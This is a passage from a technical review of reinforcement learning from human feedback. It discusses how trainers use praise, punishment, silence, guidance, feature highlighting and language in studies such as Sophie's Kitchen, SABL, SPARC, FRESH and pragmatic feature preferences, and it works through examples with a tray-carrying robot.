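Across the two studies, trainers mostly praised in 125 sessions, gave both praise and punishment in 93, mostly punished in six and were mostly silent in three. The researchers had recruited some participants from dog-training groups, and in the first study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on praise. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk, by contrast, gave both kinds of feedback in about 86 per cent of sessions and mostly praised in about 11 per cent, whether the learner looked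 like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. These figures leave out sessions in which the learner got less than half the task right.

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two algorithms that turn feedback into numbers. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as 0, as Cobot did. SABL learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for the others. But this version of SABL assumed that μ⁺ and μ⁻ were equal, so it also ignored silence, and its advantage must have come from something other than how it treated silence. The numerical algorithms added up every press after an action, which made a burst of mistaken presses harder to undo. They also averaged the rewards for each action, so an action punished once scored the same as an action punished five times, whereas SABL would treat five punishments as much stronger evidence than one.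 The study didn't test these differences separately.

The second study tested the value of interpreting silence by comparing SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. The two learned the first three-quarters of the task equally fast, as expected if I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence. These results are good evidence that silence can help an agent learn from real people, though only 26 participants trained an agent to the end, and nearly all the participants had experience with dogs. Trainers who give both kinds of feedback would leave I-SABL fewer silences to interpret.

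### Policy shaping with human teachers

The tests of Advise had used only simulated teachers. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers. It also gives another reason to prefer policy shaping to adding up rewards. If only the final result matters, a teacher whose rewards are added up must make the total the same along every good route. Her punishment for causing a problem must also outweigh all her later praise for dealing with it. A teacher who only judges each action doesn't have to balance these totals.

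The volunteers watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move so that they had time to respond. The researchers then gave each volunteer's labels to an agent that also learned from the game's reward. They assumed C = 0.7 and used the formula that evaluates each action separately, so two actions in the same state could both be rated good.

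For comparison, a simulated teacher labelled the same moves. It compared each move with one policy that always won, and marked any departure as bad. The table gives the average score over 1,000 games of learning on two boards. Each win was worth 500 points.

| Teacher | Smaller score gap: board 2 | Larger score gap: board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
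| Volunteers, told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| Volunteers, told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do best. They suggest that the volunteers did better because they recognised several ways to win, while the simulated teacher punished good moves that weren't part of its own plan. The simulated teacher also gave no feedback on moves it had not met while learning to win, so it may have done worse because it gave less information. The difference is larger than the reported margins of error, but those margins count each volunteer's 30 learning runs as separate samples, so they understate the uncertainty from having only 26 volunteers.

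Without instructions about silence, the volunteers were silent about 30 per cent of the time. The agent learned better when it treated silence as approval, even with volunteers who had been told that silence meant "could do better". In a control test, labelling every move in the videos "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad", because the researchers had played the games themselves and most of the moves were better than random. Treating silence as approval would therefore have helped whatever the volunteers meant by it, so the result doesn't show that people naturally use silence to approve.

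### When the model of the teacher is wrong

An agent that treats rewards as evidence needs a model of the person who gives them, and its confidence is only as reliable as that model. Advise assumes that each label has an independent chance of being wrong. Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If the tray robot's teacher wrongly believes that quick steps are safe and labels one "right" five times, Advise with C = 0.8 assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to quick steps being optimal, even though the five labels provide little more evidence than one.

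The third view raises a different difficulty, because the teacher judges an action against what the robot usually does. She might call quick steps "right" five times while they are an improvement, and "wrong" five times once the robot usually does better. D is then 0, so the formula for a single action gives a quick step a 50 per cent chance of being optimal, even though she never thought it was. MacGlashan and colleagues describe their study of trainers' changing judgements as a warning to anyone whose algorithm assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

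An agent with a single fixed C would also treat the inconsistency that Ji and Chen found in the ratings as random error, even if some of it came from a deliberate change of standards.

Teachers' habits of staying silent also change. One of Loftin and colleagues' participants let early mistakes pass because the dog was new to the task, but punished later ones. In the first study, ten of the 64 sessions that began mostly with praise ended with both praise and punishment. I-SABL can learn a teacher's unknown habit, but it assumes that the habit stays the same throughout.

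Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015), in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, saw a larger change when 30 Mechanical Turk workers trained a simulated dog to follow commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". In about four-fifths of training runs, the workers were silent after most correct actions and most wrong ones. In 90 per cent of the cases where workers went from mostly punishing to mostly staying silent, the dog had already learned the command. The researchers think the workers were by then just checking its performance, so their silence had a different meaning than it did during teaching.

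### Behaviours the agent has not considered

Advise in its original form also assumes one optimal action per state. If the tray robot can pass the lamp equally well on either side, praise for going left lowers its estimate that going right is correct. Griffith and colleagues removed such ties from their games by adding a small penalty to the extra optimal actions. A real teacher's task may have many ties, and Cederborg and colleagues' simulated teacher illustrates how insisting on one solution can do harm.

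Peng and colleagues avoid this assumption by inferring a goal instead of a separate action for each state. The agent has a list of possible goals and a planner that finds every best action for each. Praise for an action raises the probability of every goal the action would serve. The agent can then act correctly in places where it has never received feedback, and it treats two equally short routes as equally good. The workers' dogs learned the right behaviour in 90 per cent of tasks this way.

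But the method can only find a goal on its list. If the list contains "reach the counter quickly" and "reach the counter without spilling", and the teacher wants the robot to wait until the lamp is off, the robot will become confident in whichever of the two listed goals fits her presses better, even if neither fits well. A longer list could include goals that depend on different features of the state, which is the concern of the fifth view.

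### Which action a label is about

Even if a press is treated as evidence, it can be unclear which moment it refers to. Griffith and colleagues assume that each label concerns the action the agent has just taken, and they leave delayed feedback to future work. Cederborg and colleagues made Pac-Man pause, and Loftin and colleagues left two seconds between rats. Even with that gap, about 8.5 per cent of the labels Loftin's volunteers gave were wrong, and one volunteer complained that their "timing was off".

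Peng and colleagues observed how a late press can mislead an agent. A trainer would punish the same action twice in quick succession. After the first press the dog planned a new action, and the second press arrived before the dog could carry it out. The dog treated the second press as punishment for the new plan and sometimes went back to what it had been doing. The researchers suggest that this is one reason dogs that took small, fast steps learned 78 per cent of their tasks, compared with 91 to 93 per cent for the others, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

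Griffith's and Loftin's teams both suggest borrowing TAMER's solution of spreading each label over several recent actions. That would help when the teacher reacts slowly but, as with TAMER, not when the teacher's feedback is about an upcoming action.

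## What people tried to say with rewards in Sophie's Kitchen

The more often people reward an action before the agent takes it, the more serious this problem is. The main evidence on how often they do so is the cake-baking study mentioned earlier. Thomaz and colleagues ran it in Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which players send rewards to a simulated robot and can click on an object to show what a reward is about. The study is therefore also evidence about whether people want to reward one part of a scene instead of the whole. Its wider aim was to let people train assistive robots through natural interaction, which Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal call interactive reinforcement learning in *Real-time Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Robots*.

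### The kitchen

The robot, Sophie, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use the object it is holding on another one. The flour, eggs and spoon never change. The bowl can be empty or contain flour, eggs, both, or mixed batter, and the tray can be empty or contain batter or a cake. To bake a cake, Sophie has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven.

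A state consists of the positions of Sophie and all five objects, plus the contents of the bowl and tray. The game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, are "disasters", which bring a reward of −1 and send Sophie back to the start.

Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of every action value Q(s, a) and corrects it after each step:

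Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α was 0.3 and the discount factor γ was 0.75. The algorithm treated human reward as part of r, in line with the first view.

Players could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse up for a green, positive message or down for a red, negative one. If they sent two during the same step, only the later one counted. A message was about everything in general unless the player began the drag on an object, which made the message about that object. The written instructions compared this to saying, "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about".

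Thomaz (2006) explains in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that the researchers included object rewards to test whether people would rather give feedback on particular aspects of a state than on the entire state. The researchers called the object a player clicked the reward's "aboutness". The game logged it, but the learning algorithm ignored it. A reward for the bowl changed the value of Sophie's last action in one complete state, which included the locations of the eggs, flour, spoon and tray. If the eggs had been somewhere else, the same reward would have changed a different entry in the algorithm's table of values.

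### Rewards for the next object

The 18 volunteers played for as long as they liked, and the researchers paid them more if Sophie could then bake the cake without help. Thirteen taught her the task, one failed, and a software error on the first day interrupted the other four. Some analyses cover only the 13 who succeeded. Thomaz and colleagues don't list those analyses, but they used everyone's data for results on overall reward behaviour. The main findings on guidance also appear to include all 18.

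Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had just used, although rewards meant as feedback on what it had just done should have concerned that object. In interviews, many players said they had used object rewards to show which object Sophie should or shouldn't use next. Others had tried this but thought it "didn't seem to be working", and some hadn't understood what object rewards would mean to the robot.

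The researchers then looked for rewards that could only be guidance. They chose rewards for an empty bowl or an empty tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. They reasoned that nobody would give these as praise, because the game begins with the bowl and tray like this and it is not a step towards a cake. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards, and over half gave a substantial share of their bowl and tray rewards in this way. The researchers left out the other three objects because some players had Sophie put things back on the shelf after using them, so a reward for the flour there might have been praise for tidying up. Thomaz and Breazeal give this reason in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an earlier article with the same main title as the thesis.

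Q-learning credits guidance to the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf, and the player sends +1 about the bowl, meaning "pick this up next". If all values start at 0, the value of putting down the spoon rises to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, ignoring the game's small penalty for each step, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at 0. With all five objects on the shelf, Sophie can pick up any of them or turn either way, so it has one chance in seven of doing what the player wanted. The next time Sophie holds the spoon in the same situation, it will tend to put the spoon down again.

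### How strong the evidence for guidance is

Many players likely did try to guide Sophie, since the interviews and the log both support this. But the log is weaker evidence than the figure of 15 out of 18 makes it seem.

The figure for the last object used doesn't separate guidance from late feedback. A player who clicked on the eggs after Sophie had moved on to the spoon might have been responding late rather than guiding her. When Sophie used the flour on the bowl, either could count as the last object. Players below 50 per cent may also have been giving some feedback. Random clicks on five objects would match the last one about a fifth of the time, so someone whose rewards matched it 40 per cent of the time was still favouring it.

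Rewards given to the empty bowl and tray are a better test, but those given to the tray have another possible explanation. In Thomaz's example of a successful sequence, the tray stays empty on the shelf while Sophie fetches the flour, eggs and spoon, and then Sophie turns back to the shelf to get it. A player who rewarded the tray at that moment might have been praising the turn, which would be ordinary feedback on the last action. Players also practised sending messages before they pressed "Start", when the bowl and tray were both empty on the shelf. If the log included this practice, some of those messages would look like guidance.

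The design of the game also encouraged guidance. Players couldn't tell Sophie what to do, so pointing at things was the only way to suggest a next step. The instructions described pointing with words that people might also use to draw someone's attention to an object. The results therefore show what people do with a reward they can point with, but not how often they use a plain "good" button for guidance. The researchers had no comparable test for rewards that weren't about an object.

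The sample was also small and unusual. The researchers recruited players from the MIT campus, and the players rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average. People with less experience might use the rewards differently, as might people teaching a task where the next step doesn't usually involve picking something up.

### More praise, more rewards and fewer clicks on objects

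Most rewards were positive (69.8 per cent on average), and most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation, that Sophie earned more praise as she improved.

The researchers suggest that players were encouraging Sophie as they would a person, and several players said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Players may also have given up on negative rewards because punishment seemed to have no effect. Q-learning lowers the value of a punished action, but the player may not see any change until Sophie returns to the same state. Guidance could also explain part of the imbalance, because a player who points out the next object will usually send a positive message. Under the first view, the extra praise can lead an agent into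 the loops described earlier.

Players also sent rewards increasingly often through the first three quarters of a session, and averaged 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session. The researchers had expected the rate to fall, as it did with Cobot. In interviews, players said they gave more rewards once they realised the rewards were helping. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. This description fits Q-learning in the game, because Sophie explored almost at random during an attempt and showed what it had learned only when it started again.

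The third view predicts that teachers will praise a step less as the agent masters it. The rising rate of rewards doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it measures how many rewards people sent, not how large they were or which actions they were for. A player might have stopped praising Sophie for picking up the bowl and started praising Sophie for stirring.

Many players tried object rewards early on but had mostly stopped by the last quarter, often because the rewards seemed to make no difference. The players were right, since the algorithm treated a reward for the bowl exactly like a general one. They might have kept using object rewards if Sophie had responded to them, so the decline isn't evidence that people have no use for rewards about part of a scene.

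### A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal responded by separating guidance from feedback. They also proposed a third channel for encouragement, but their algorithm handled those messages as ordinary rewards. In the new version of the game, the player right-clicks on an object to draw a yellow square around it. Sophie pauses for 1.5 seconds before each action to give the player time to do this, and then:

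1. If the player has marked an object, Sophie chooses at random among the actions that involve it.
2. If not, Sophie chooses in the usual way from the learned values.
3. After the action, Sophie waits briefly for a reward and updates the value of that action.

Guidance now affects only the next choice, and rewards affect only the value of the last action. If all five objects are on the shelf and the player marks the bowl, the mark reduces Sophie's seven possible actions to one. It doesn't change any values, so Sophie still learns from the rewards that follow whether picking up the bowl was a good idea. This version no longer has object rewards.

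Thomaz tested the change in two ways. First, she trained Sophie herself, ten times with guidance and ten times without, on an easier task that left out the spoon. She rewarded or punished every action in both conditions, and in the guided runs she also gave guidance at every opportunity. Then she recruited people to play the full game with guidance and compared them with a group who could give only feedback. Her statistics imply about 28 players in all. The table gives the averages.

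| Measure | Thomaz, feedback only | Thomaz, with guidance | Players, feedback only | Players, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816.4 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failures before the first cake | 4.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |

All the differences were statistically significant. With guidance, Sophie also spent 72 per cent of its time in states that lie on a reasonably short route to a cake, compared with 60 per cent without guidance.

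Players with guidance may have made fewer attempts partly because they decided to stop after fewer successes. If every attempt ended in either a failure or a cake, players without guidance had about 9.6 successes on average and those with guidance had 2.8, which would account for about half of the difference of 14 attempts. The number of failures before the first cake doesn't depend on when players decided to stop, and it was still 41 per cent lower with guidance.

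The experiment shows that ordinary people can use a guidance channel and that Sophie learns faster when they do. The faster learning was to be expected, because a message that narrows seven actions to one gives the robot a lot of information. The experiment doesn't confirm that the earlier object rewards were guidance. To confirm that, Thomaz would have needed to use an algorithm that treated some of those rewards as suggestions for the next step, and test whether Sophie learned better from them.

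### Showing the player what Sophie might do

A person can give better guidance if she knows what the agent is considering. Thomaz tested this online with a shorter task that had no bowl or spoon. In one version, before choosing what to do, Sophie looked in turn at the object involved in each action whose value was close to the highest, spending a second on each.

Players gave a larger share of their guidance when Sophie was undecided if the robot used the gaze, which suggests that they noticed it. With the gaze, 48 per cent of guidance came when Sophie had three or more equally good options, compared with 36 per cent without it. The share that came when Sophie had three or fewer fell from 85 to 79 per cent. (Both categories include exactly three options, so the percentages add up to more than 100.) Players' messages therefore depended on what they could see of the robot's plans as well as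 on the task.

In another online experiment, a reward below −0.25 referred both to the action Sophie had just taken and to the one it should take next. When a player sent such a reward, Sophie lowered the value of its last action as usual and then undid the action if it could. For example, it could put down an object it had just picked up, but it couldn't undo pouring flour into the tray.

Across 97 players, Sophie failed an average of 4.4 times when it could undo its actions and 6.9 times when it could not. With undo, it first reached the goal after 165 actions instead of 209. The total number of actions also fell, from 256 to 224, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Thomaz had suggested that people avoid punishment because it seems to do nothing, and the undo response gave punishment a visible effect. She reports how well Sophie learned, but not whether players punished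 it more often.

### Full control in the same kitchen

If people use rewards to guide what the robot does next, they might prefer to control its actions directly. *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 40 people in a rebuilt version of the kitchen. Each person used two systems for three sessions each, and half the people started with each system.

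The two systems were Thomaz and Breazeal's redesigned version, with rewards, guidance, gaze and undo, and SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). With SPARC, Sophie looks at the object or place involved in its next action and waits two seconds. If the teacher does nothing, Sophie carries out the action and the algorithm gives it a reward of 0.25. If the teacher clicks on something else, Sophie carries out the action the teacher chose, and the algorithm gives that action 0.5. The teacher never sends a separate reward, and it is always clear which action a click refers to, because Sophie has shown what it is about to do.

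Only 12.5 per cent of participants taught the whole task with rewards and guidance. With SPARC, they succeeded in 79 of 120 sessions. In the first session, the median teaching time was 16 minutes with rewards and guidance and 9 minutes with SPARC. Participants also found SPARC less demanding, and 38 of the 40 preferred it. Half of all participants explained their preference in terms of control or being able to tell the robot what to do. Ten thought rewards and guidance were more natural, for reasons such as "People learn from their mistakes faster".

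The success rate with rewards and guidance was low, whereas nearly everyone in the first study succeeded even without a guidance channel. Senft and colleagues point out that their participants knew less about machine learning, rating their familiarity at 1.8 out of 5. They also think that many participants didn't reward correct actions consistently.

A change to the algorithm probably made such lapses more harmful. In ordinary Q-learning, the reward for a finished cake gradually raises the values of the steps that led to it. Senft and colleagues wanted Sophie to learn only from its teacher, so they removed this effect from both systems by replacing the best value in the next state with the best value in the current one. An early step, such as putting the bowl on the table, then gained no value from the finished cake, and the teacher had to reward it directly. SPARC gave these rewards automatically,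 but with the other system, if the teacher forgot one, nothing taught Sophie to repeat the step. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of the original system.

The study by Senft and colleagues supports the idea that people want to tell a robot what to do next and will gladly do so when they have the means. It gives less evidence about what people mean by a reward. Participants had a separate guidance channel from the start and no object rewards, so Senft and colleagues could not check whether people would again use rewards to point at the next object.

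SPARC treats silence as approval, so if the teacher looks away for two seconds, Sophie may carry out a bad action and receive a reward of 0.25 for it. Some of these mistakes led Sophie to turn left and right repeatedly until the teacher stepped in.

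## The fifth view: a reward about some features of the state

In Sophie's Kitchen, a player could click on the bowl to show that a reward was about the bowl, but the algorithm still credited the complete state. On the fifth view, it should credit only the features the reward was about. A teacher who rewards the tray robot because the cup is upright isn't judging the lamp, so the robot should value the scene equally whether the lamp is on or off.

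Let K be the set of features that a reward depends on, and let s_K be what remains of state s when only those features are kept. A feature-subset reward is a reward function of the form

R(s) = g(s_K),

where g can be any function of the features in K. Two states that agree on every feature in K have the same reward, however much they differ in other ways. If the teacher judges actions, g also takes the action as an input, and R(s, a) = g(s_K, a).

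A Markov decision process can include such a reward without changes, because a function that ignores the lamp is still a function of the state. But the agent has to find out what is in K. A designer can combine this view with any of the other four, because it doesn't determine which moment a press refers to or whether the agent should add rewards up.

### Fewer values to learn

Suppose the robot's state has three binary features: whether the cup is upright, whether the robot is near the table, and whether the lamp is on. A table with a reward for each full state has 2³ = 8 entries. If the reward depends only on whether the cup is upright, the table needs just 2. With 20 binary features, the full table would have over a million entries, while the table for the cup would still have 2.

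The number of possible reward functions falls even faster. If every reward is either "good" or "bad", there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in the table for eight states. Only eight of them depend on at most one feature. Each of the three features could be good when present or good when absent, which gives six, and the reward could also be always good or always bad. A few presses can rule out most of these eight, but they can't settle the reward for every state if all 256 are possible.

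The contents of K depend on what the teacher is judging. If she rewards states and leaves the planning to the robot, K might contain only the cup. The robot must still keep track of the table, because bumping into it could topple the cup, but the table affects the transition probabilities, not the reward. If she judges actions and has already considered their consequences, as TAMER assumes, her approval of a slow step may also depend on the table. K would then be larger, even though her goal of keeping the cup upright is the same.

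### Working out what three rewards were about

Each state is a list of three features (cup upright, near the table, lamp on), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The teacher presses "good" at (1, 1, 1), "good" at (1, 0, 1) and "bad" at (0, 1, 1). The robot considers three hypotheses, one for each feature, that she approves of a state exactly when that feature is 1. It starts with equal probabilities and assumes that 10 per cent of her labels are wrong. After each label, it therefore multiplies a hypothesis's probability by 0.9 if the label fits the hypothesis and by 0.1 if it doesn't, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

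| After | Upright | Near the table | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "Good" at (1, 1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "Good" at (1, 0, 1) | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| "Bad" at (0, 1, 1) | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

For the last row, "upright" matches all three labels and gets 0.9³ = 0.729. "Lamp" matches two and gets 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081, and "table" matches one and gets 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009. Dividing each by their sum, 0.819, gives the probabilities in the table.

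The first reward gives the robot no evidence for one hypothesis over another, because all three features were present and every hypothesis predicted the reward. A hundred more presses in the same state would still leave the hypotheses equally likely. The robot learns about K only when the features vary separately.

The robot can now predict approval in states it has never visited. For example, if the cup is upright, the table is far away and the lamp is off, it expects approval with probability 0.81. An agent with a separate entry for each full state would have learned nothing about that state. If the teacher presses "good" there, the probability that the reward is about the cup being upright rises to about 0.99.

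As with Advise, the calculation assumes that the teacher's errors are independent and that her standards stay the same. The robot also needs a variety of states to tell the hypotheses apart, and a teacher could save it much of this work by indicating which features she means.

### Letting the teacher point

People often describe a task by talking about objects. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain how to play a version of Mario Bros. All five talked about objects such as enemies and coins, and none gave a number for a distance or a speed.

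*Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) had introduced a method that uses such explanations. The agent keeps a separate table of action values for each type of object. The table for coins records only where a coin is relative to Mario and whether Mario can jump. A person advises one action for each type of object, such as jumping to the right for coins. Whenever a coin appears in a new position, the agent tries the advised action there a fixed number of times, for instance 25, apart from occasional random exploration. It updates the action's value from the game's reward during these trials, and afterwards relies only on the values in the table.

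The person therefore chooses the object, and the agent learns where the advice applies. One agent was advised to jump quickly to the right when it met a Goomba, a common enemy. It learned that this worked when the Goomba was a medium distance to the right, but not when the Goomba was directly overhead.

After 400 trials, an agent given the best participant's advice fell into chasms about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for an agent without advice. An agent given deliberately harmful advice had recovered by then and also fell 34 per cent of the time. Mediocre advice could be harder to recover from than harmful advice, because an agent following it earned some reward and was slower to find something better.

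If the agent considers each object separately, it has to combine the results when several are in view. In an example from Krening and colleagues, moving right is worth 10 for a nearby coin but −50 for a nearby enemy. An agent that considers only the coin would walk into the enemy. Adding the values gives −40, so the agent avoids the move. The researchers used this sum when they let people give warnings as well as advice, and the agent earned about twice as much reward. The warnings may not explain the whole increase, since the agent had also begun to consider all the objects together.

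The chasm result comes from the best of only five advisers. Also, the advice was about actions, while the rewards came from the game. The experiment supports the idea that people naturally refer to parts of a scene and that an agent can use those references, but it doesn't show that someone who presses "good" has one object in mind.

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, in *Toward Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Partial States for Social HRI*, apply the idea directly to rewards. Their teacher highlights the features that matter, and the robot stores the reward with an action and a partial state, which contains only those features. To choose an action in a new state s, the robot compares s with each stored partial state s′ and calculates their similarity:

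similarity = 1 − (sum of squared differences over the highlighted features) / (number of highlighted features).

All features lie between 0 and 1. For each action, the robot finds the most similar partial state and multiplies that partial state's reward by the similarity. It then takes the action with the highest product.

Suppose the tray robot's teacher gives +1 for a slow step at (1, 1, 1) and highlights the cup and the table. With the lamp off, the similarity is still 1, so the robot predicts the full reward. If it had stored all three features, the similarity would be 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Each irrelevant feature that changed would make the robot rely less on what it had learned.

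Senft and colleagues designed this for a robot that plays a game about food chains with a child while an adult supervises on a tablet. If the robot proposes moving the eagle to the rat, the tablet highlights both animals. The adult can let the move go ahead (a reward of +1), cancel it (−1), or correct the highlighted features. The highlighting also shows the adult why the robot chose the move, so she can catch a good choice made for a bad reason. The paper describes the algorithm and the interface but reports no results.

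Pointing can be ambiguous too. In this game, highlighting the eagle and the rat selects the distance between them and the energy of each. An adult who cares only that the eagle is hungry cannot show this by highlighting the animals. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that different people may interpret the same highlight differently.

### Separate questions about states and actions

A simpler option is to ask the teacher whether she is judging the state or the action. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2020) show a teacher recordings of an agent's play, which can run more slowly than the game. She can label an action or a state good or bad, say she can't tell, or skip the rest of the recording. Because she labels particular steps, the agent doesn't have to estimate her reaction time.

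Ten neural networks learn to predict the labels for states, and ten learn to predict the labels for actions. The system treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. When the predictors agree closely enough that a state is good, or that the agent took the best action, the agent receives a small bonus on top of the game's reward.

In Bowling, FRESH scored 187 on average, about 21 per cent more than a human expert. In Skiing, it matched the expert's score of −4,400. Standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms did much worse in both games. Deep TAMER had already scored about 180 in Bowling without using the game's reward, so that comparison does not clearly show that asking two questions helps.

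Xiao and colleagues' results with only one kind of label are a better test. The agent did only slightly worse with action labels alone than with both kinds, but it didn't achieve a high score with state labels alone. This fits Knox and Stone's tentative conclusion that human reward mostly ranks actions, although the people here knew whether they were judging an action or a state. The result may also depend on the game, since in Bowling a good throw and a bad one start from much the same screen.

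The bonuses could also trap the agent in loops, as we would expect from the first view. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty when the screen barely changed. Their questions make it possible to tell whether a label is about a state or an action, but not which features matter, because a person who labels a screen "good" is labelling the whole screen.

### Learning from what the teacher says

A teacher can identify a feature in words, without a special interface. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each feature has a weight and that the reward is the sum of the weights of the features present. The agent estimates how positive each message is and which features it is about, then adjusts the weights so that the average weight of those features moves towards the message's sentiment.

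The features depend on the type of message:

- "Good job" is evaluative, so it concerns all the features of what the agent just did.
- "Top left would have been better" is imperative, so it concerns the features of the action it recommends.
- "The light-blue squares are high valued" is descriptive, so it concerns only the features it mentions.

Applied to the tray robot, their method treats "good job" and "I like the cup upright" differently. Suppose each weight starts at 0 with a variance of 25, each message has a sentiment of +15, and the noise in the sentiment has a variance of 0.5, as in the researchers' model. After "good job" at (1, 1, 1), the weights for the cup, the table and the lamp all rise to about 14.2. After "I like the cup upright", the weight for the cup rises to about 14.7 and the others stay at 0, so one message singles out the cup, which took three button presses in the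 earlier example.

Sumers and colleagues first had 104 pairs of people play a game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth from −10 to 10 points. The other, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. About 63 per cent of rounds included evaluative messages, 34 per cent descriptive ones and 6 per cent imperative ones. Teachers tended to describe features early on and switch to praise as the learner improved. If people do the same with robots, an agent that accepts only "good" and "bad" misses the most specific feedback early on, when it has learned the least.

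The researchers then paired each of 148 new people with one of three artificial learners. The "literal" learner worked as described above. The "pragmatic" learner added two assumptions about how people talk. It treated a neutral message such as "pink circles" as praise for pink circles, and it lowered the weights of features that a message didn't mention. The third learner was a neural network trained on the human pairs' games.

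The scores, as a percentage of the highest possible, were 34.7 for the literal learner, 35.0 for the network and 42.8 for the pragmatic learner. Human learners had scored 44.3, but unlike the artificial learners, they had seen their running score. In a separate test with only descriptive messages, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal learner 40.6.

These results suggest that what people choose to mention is informative. They don't show how much of the gain came from the rule about unmentioned features, because the pragmatic learner always used both rules. That rule also pushes the weights of unmentioned features towards −30, whereas an irrelevant feature should have a weight of 0. If the tray robot used this rule, a teacher who praised the upright cup would also teach the robot to avoid lit rooms.

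### Swapping what the teacher did not mention

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) treat features a person doesn't mention as irrelevant rather than bad. The person compares two items and says which she prefers and which features made the difference. The agent then creates new comparisons by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two items and keeping her choice the same.

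For example, suppose the teacher compares two scenes. In the first, the cup is upright, the table is on the left and the lamp is on. In the second, the cup has fallen, the table is on the right and the lamp is off. The teacher prefers the first scene and says that the cup was the reason. The agent can then swap the table's position, the lamp's setting or both between the two scenes, which gives three more comparisons. If the scenes differ in five features that the teacher didn't mention, one answer gives 31 more comparisons.

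Peng and colleagues assumed that the unmentioned features didn't matter in that particular comparison, and used only the values that appeared in it. This is more cautious than assuming that the lamp never matters. In their full method, the teacher also says which item is better on each feature, and the agent fits its reward model to both kinds of choice with equal weight.

They first tested the method with a simulated person choosing mushrooms. Each mushroom had six features, such as colour, weight and smell, with three options for each. A mushroom's value depended on one, three or all six features. The full method needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward than methods that used only choices between mushrooms or that left out one of the two additions. As expected, its advantage was largest when few features mattered, because the agent then had more features to swap.

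In another test, the agent learned preferences about flights with eight features, including price and number of stops. It used descriptions that people had written for an earlier study, and the language model GPT-4 identified which features each description mentioned. The method again did better than comparisons alone, even though some descriptions were messy.

Thirty-six people answered questions about mushrooms, 12 for each of three types of question. Rewards learned from the full method's answers were again the most accurate, especially when few features mattered. People who answered the full set of questions didn't report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than people who only chose between mushrooms. People who answered questions about every feature but gave no descriptions were more frustrated and took longer.

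That last result is odd, because the full method asks for everything they were asked for, plus a description. With 12 people in each group, it may reflect who was in which group. The researchers also gave participants a reward function instead of asking for their own preferences, and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, so they knew exactly which features mattered. By contrast, someone watching a robot may not know why she approves of what it did.

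The mushroom task also avoids most of the difficulties in interpreting a button press, because each choice is separate, with no delay, sequence of actions or future reward. The tray robot could use the same method by asking "What did you like?" after a press, but it would still have to work out which moment the answer was about.

### What people leave out

Both language methods rely on people mentioning what matters, but the Mario study by Krening and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that they do. Falling into chasms was the leading cause of death, yet none of the five participants gave advice about chasms when they explained the game freely. Three did when the researchers asked for one action per object, and all five did when they filled in a list of objects. Almost nobody explained how to deal with steps, and the researchers suggest that people leave out what seems too obvious.

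The tray robot's teacher might say "good, nice and slow" without mentioning the cup, because she assumes that everyone wants the cup upright. If the robot takes her silence to mean that the cup doesn't matter, it is wrong about the most important feature. Peng and colleagues' cautious version offers some protection. It would swap an upright cup for a fallen one only if the two scenes she compared already differed in that way, and in that case she would be more likely to mention the cup.

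Asking about each feature would avoid the problem, but Peng and colleagues' participants found this tiring even with six features. The agent needs to know the person's habits before it can interpret what she leaves out, just as it does when she is silent after an action.

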